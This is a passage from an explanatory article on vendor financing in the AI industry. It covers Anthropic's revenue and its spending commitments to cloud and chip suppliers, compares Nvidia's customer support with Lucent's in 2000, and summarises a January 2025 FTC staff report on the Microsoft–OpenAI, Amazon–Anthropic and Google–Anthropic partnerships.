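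Vendors reply that people are using the products. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times the figure a year earlier, which is the best evidence that demand for its products isn't artificial. Suppliers' investments can pay for Anthropic's computing, but they don't show up as sales to its customers. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models, so some of its revenue does come from its suppliers. About 44% of revenue in the first nine months came through the clouds' marketplaces, where the buyers are mostly the clouds' own customers.

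The vendors' second reply is that they have plenty of other buyers. This is convincing for the largest companies but much less so for smaller ones. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments to each supplier with that supplier's total revenue. The commitments equaled 1.5% of revenue for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft and 4.1% for Google's parent, Alphabet, but 39% for Broadcom and 63% for SpaceX. For Nscale, a young cloud company building a data center for Anthropic, they were about 23 times revenue.

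Even the low percentages can mislead, because they compare Anthropic with everything a company sells. Amazon's 1.5% is a share of all its sales, including those from its shops. Sean calculates that Anthropic accounts for 19% of the future business under contract at Amazon's cloud division.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company bases its capacity plans on a forecast near the tenth percentile, a level of growth it expects to beat nine times out of ten. If it has kept to that, it has ordered less capacity than its central forecast would justify. But Anthropic signed most of its largest contracts after he said this.

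### The comparison with Lucent

Lucent, a leading American maker of telephone equipment in the 1990s, lent money to new phone companies so they could buy its products. By late 2000 it had promised about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, or 28% of its yearly sales of about $29 billion (excluding a chip business it later spun off).

Many of these customers had few subscribers and relied on borrowed money. When investors stopped funding them, they couldn't repay Lucent or place new orders. One of them, Winstar, had a credit line of up to $2 billion from Lucent and went bankrupt in April 2001. Lucent's sales fell to about $12 billion in the year to September 2002.

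| | Lucent, 2000 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main support for customers | Loans and guarantees | Shares, guarantees, rental promises and leases |
| Maximum future support | About $8.1 billion | About $170 billion, without share purchases |
| Yearly sales | About $29 billion | About $390 billion, at the pace of the first nine months |
| Support as a share of sales | 28% | About 43% |

By this measure, Nvidia has promised more than Lucent did, but it can bear losses much better. Its operations brought in $74 billion of cash in six months, while Lucent's produced very little. Most of Nvidia's guarantees also haven't taken effect yet.

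The customers' finances matter more than the ratio. Lucent's borrowers, such as Winstar, had little revenue and depended on lenders, while Anthropic, which has published its accounts, had about $250 billion after its listing and quarterly revenue of $17 billion. The Lucent comparison is therefore weakest for Anthropic. But $105 billion of Nvidia's $170 billion supports OpenAI, whose cash and costs are not public, so outsiders cannot properly test the comparison for OpenAI.

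Separately, the SEC accused Lucent in 2004 of wrongly recording about $1.1 billion of revenue in 2000, partly by giving customers undisclosed incentives. Lucent settled the case. Nothing similar has come to light in the AI deals, but an outsider comparing published figures would miss undisclosed side promises.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC had ordered the companies to hand over internal documents, so its staff could read contracts that investors couldn't.

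The staff found that the partnerships required the labs to spend a large part of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. This supports the critics on an important point: at least in these early deals, some of the money went back to the investor because the contract required it, whether or not the lab would have chosen that cloud anyway.

The requirement now explains less of Anthropic's spending. The minimum Anthropic has agreed to spend with Amazon is six times what Amazon has invested, so returning Amazon's money could account for at most a sixth of it. Anthropic must want the computing, or at least have wanted it when it signed.

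The FTC staff, concerned mainly about competition, warned that such deals could make it harder for labs to change suppliers, give cloud providers access to sensitive information, and leave other developers short of computing power. Forlini reports that Anthropic now warns investors of similar risks in its S-1, where it says Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first and learn about Anthropic's business in ways that help them compete. Anthropic has spread its work across four families of chips to depend less on any one supplier, but its minimum payments to all three cloud providers run until at least 2033.
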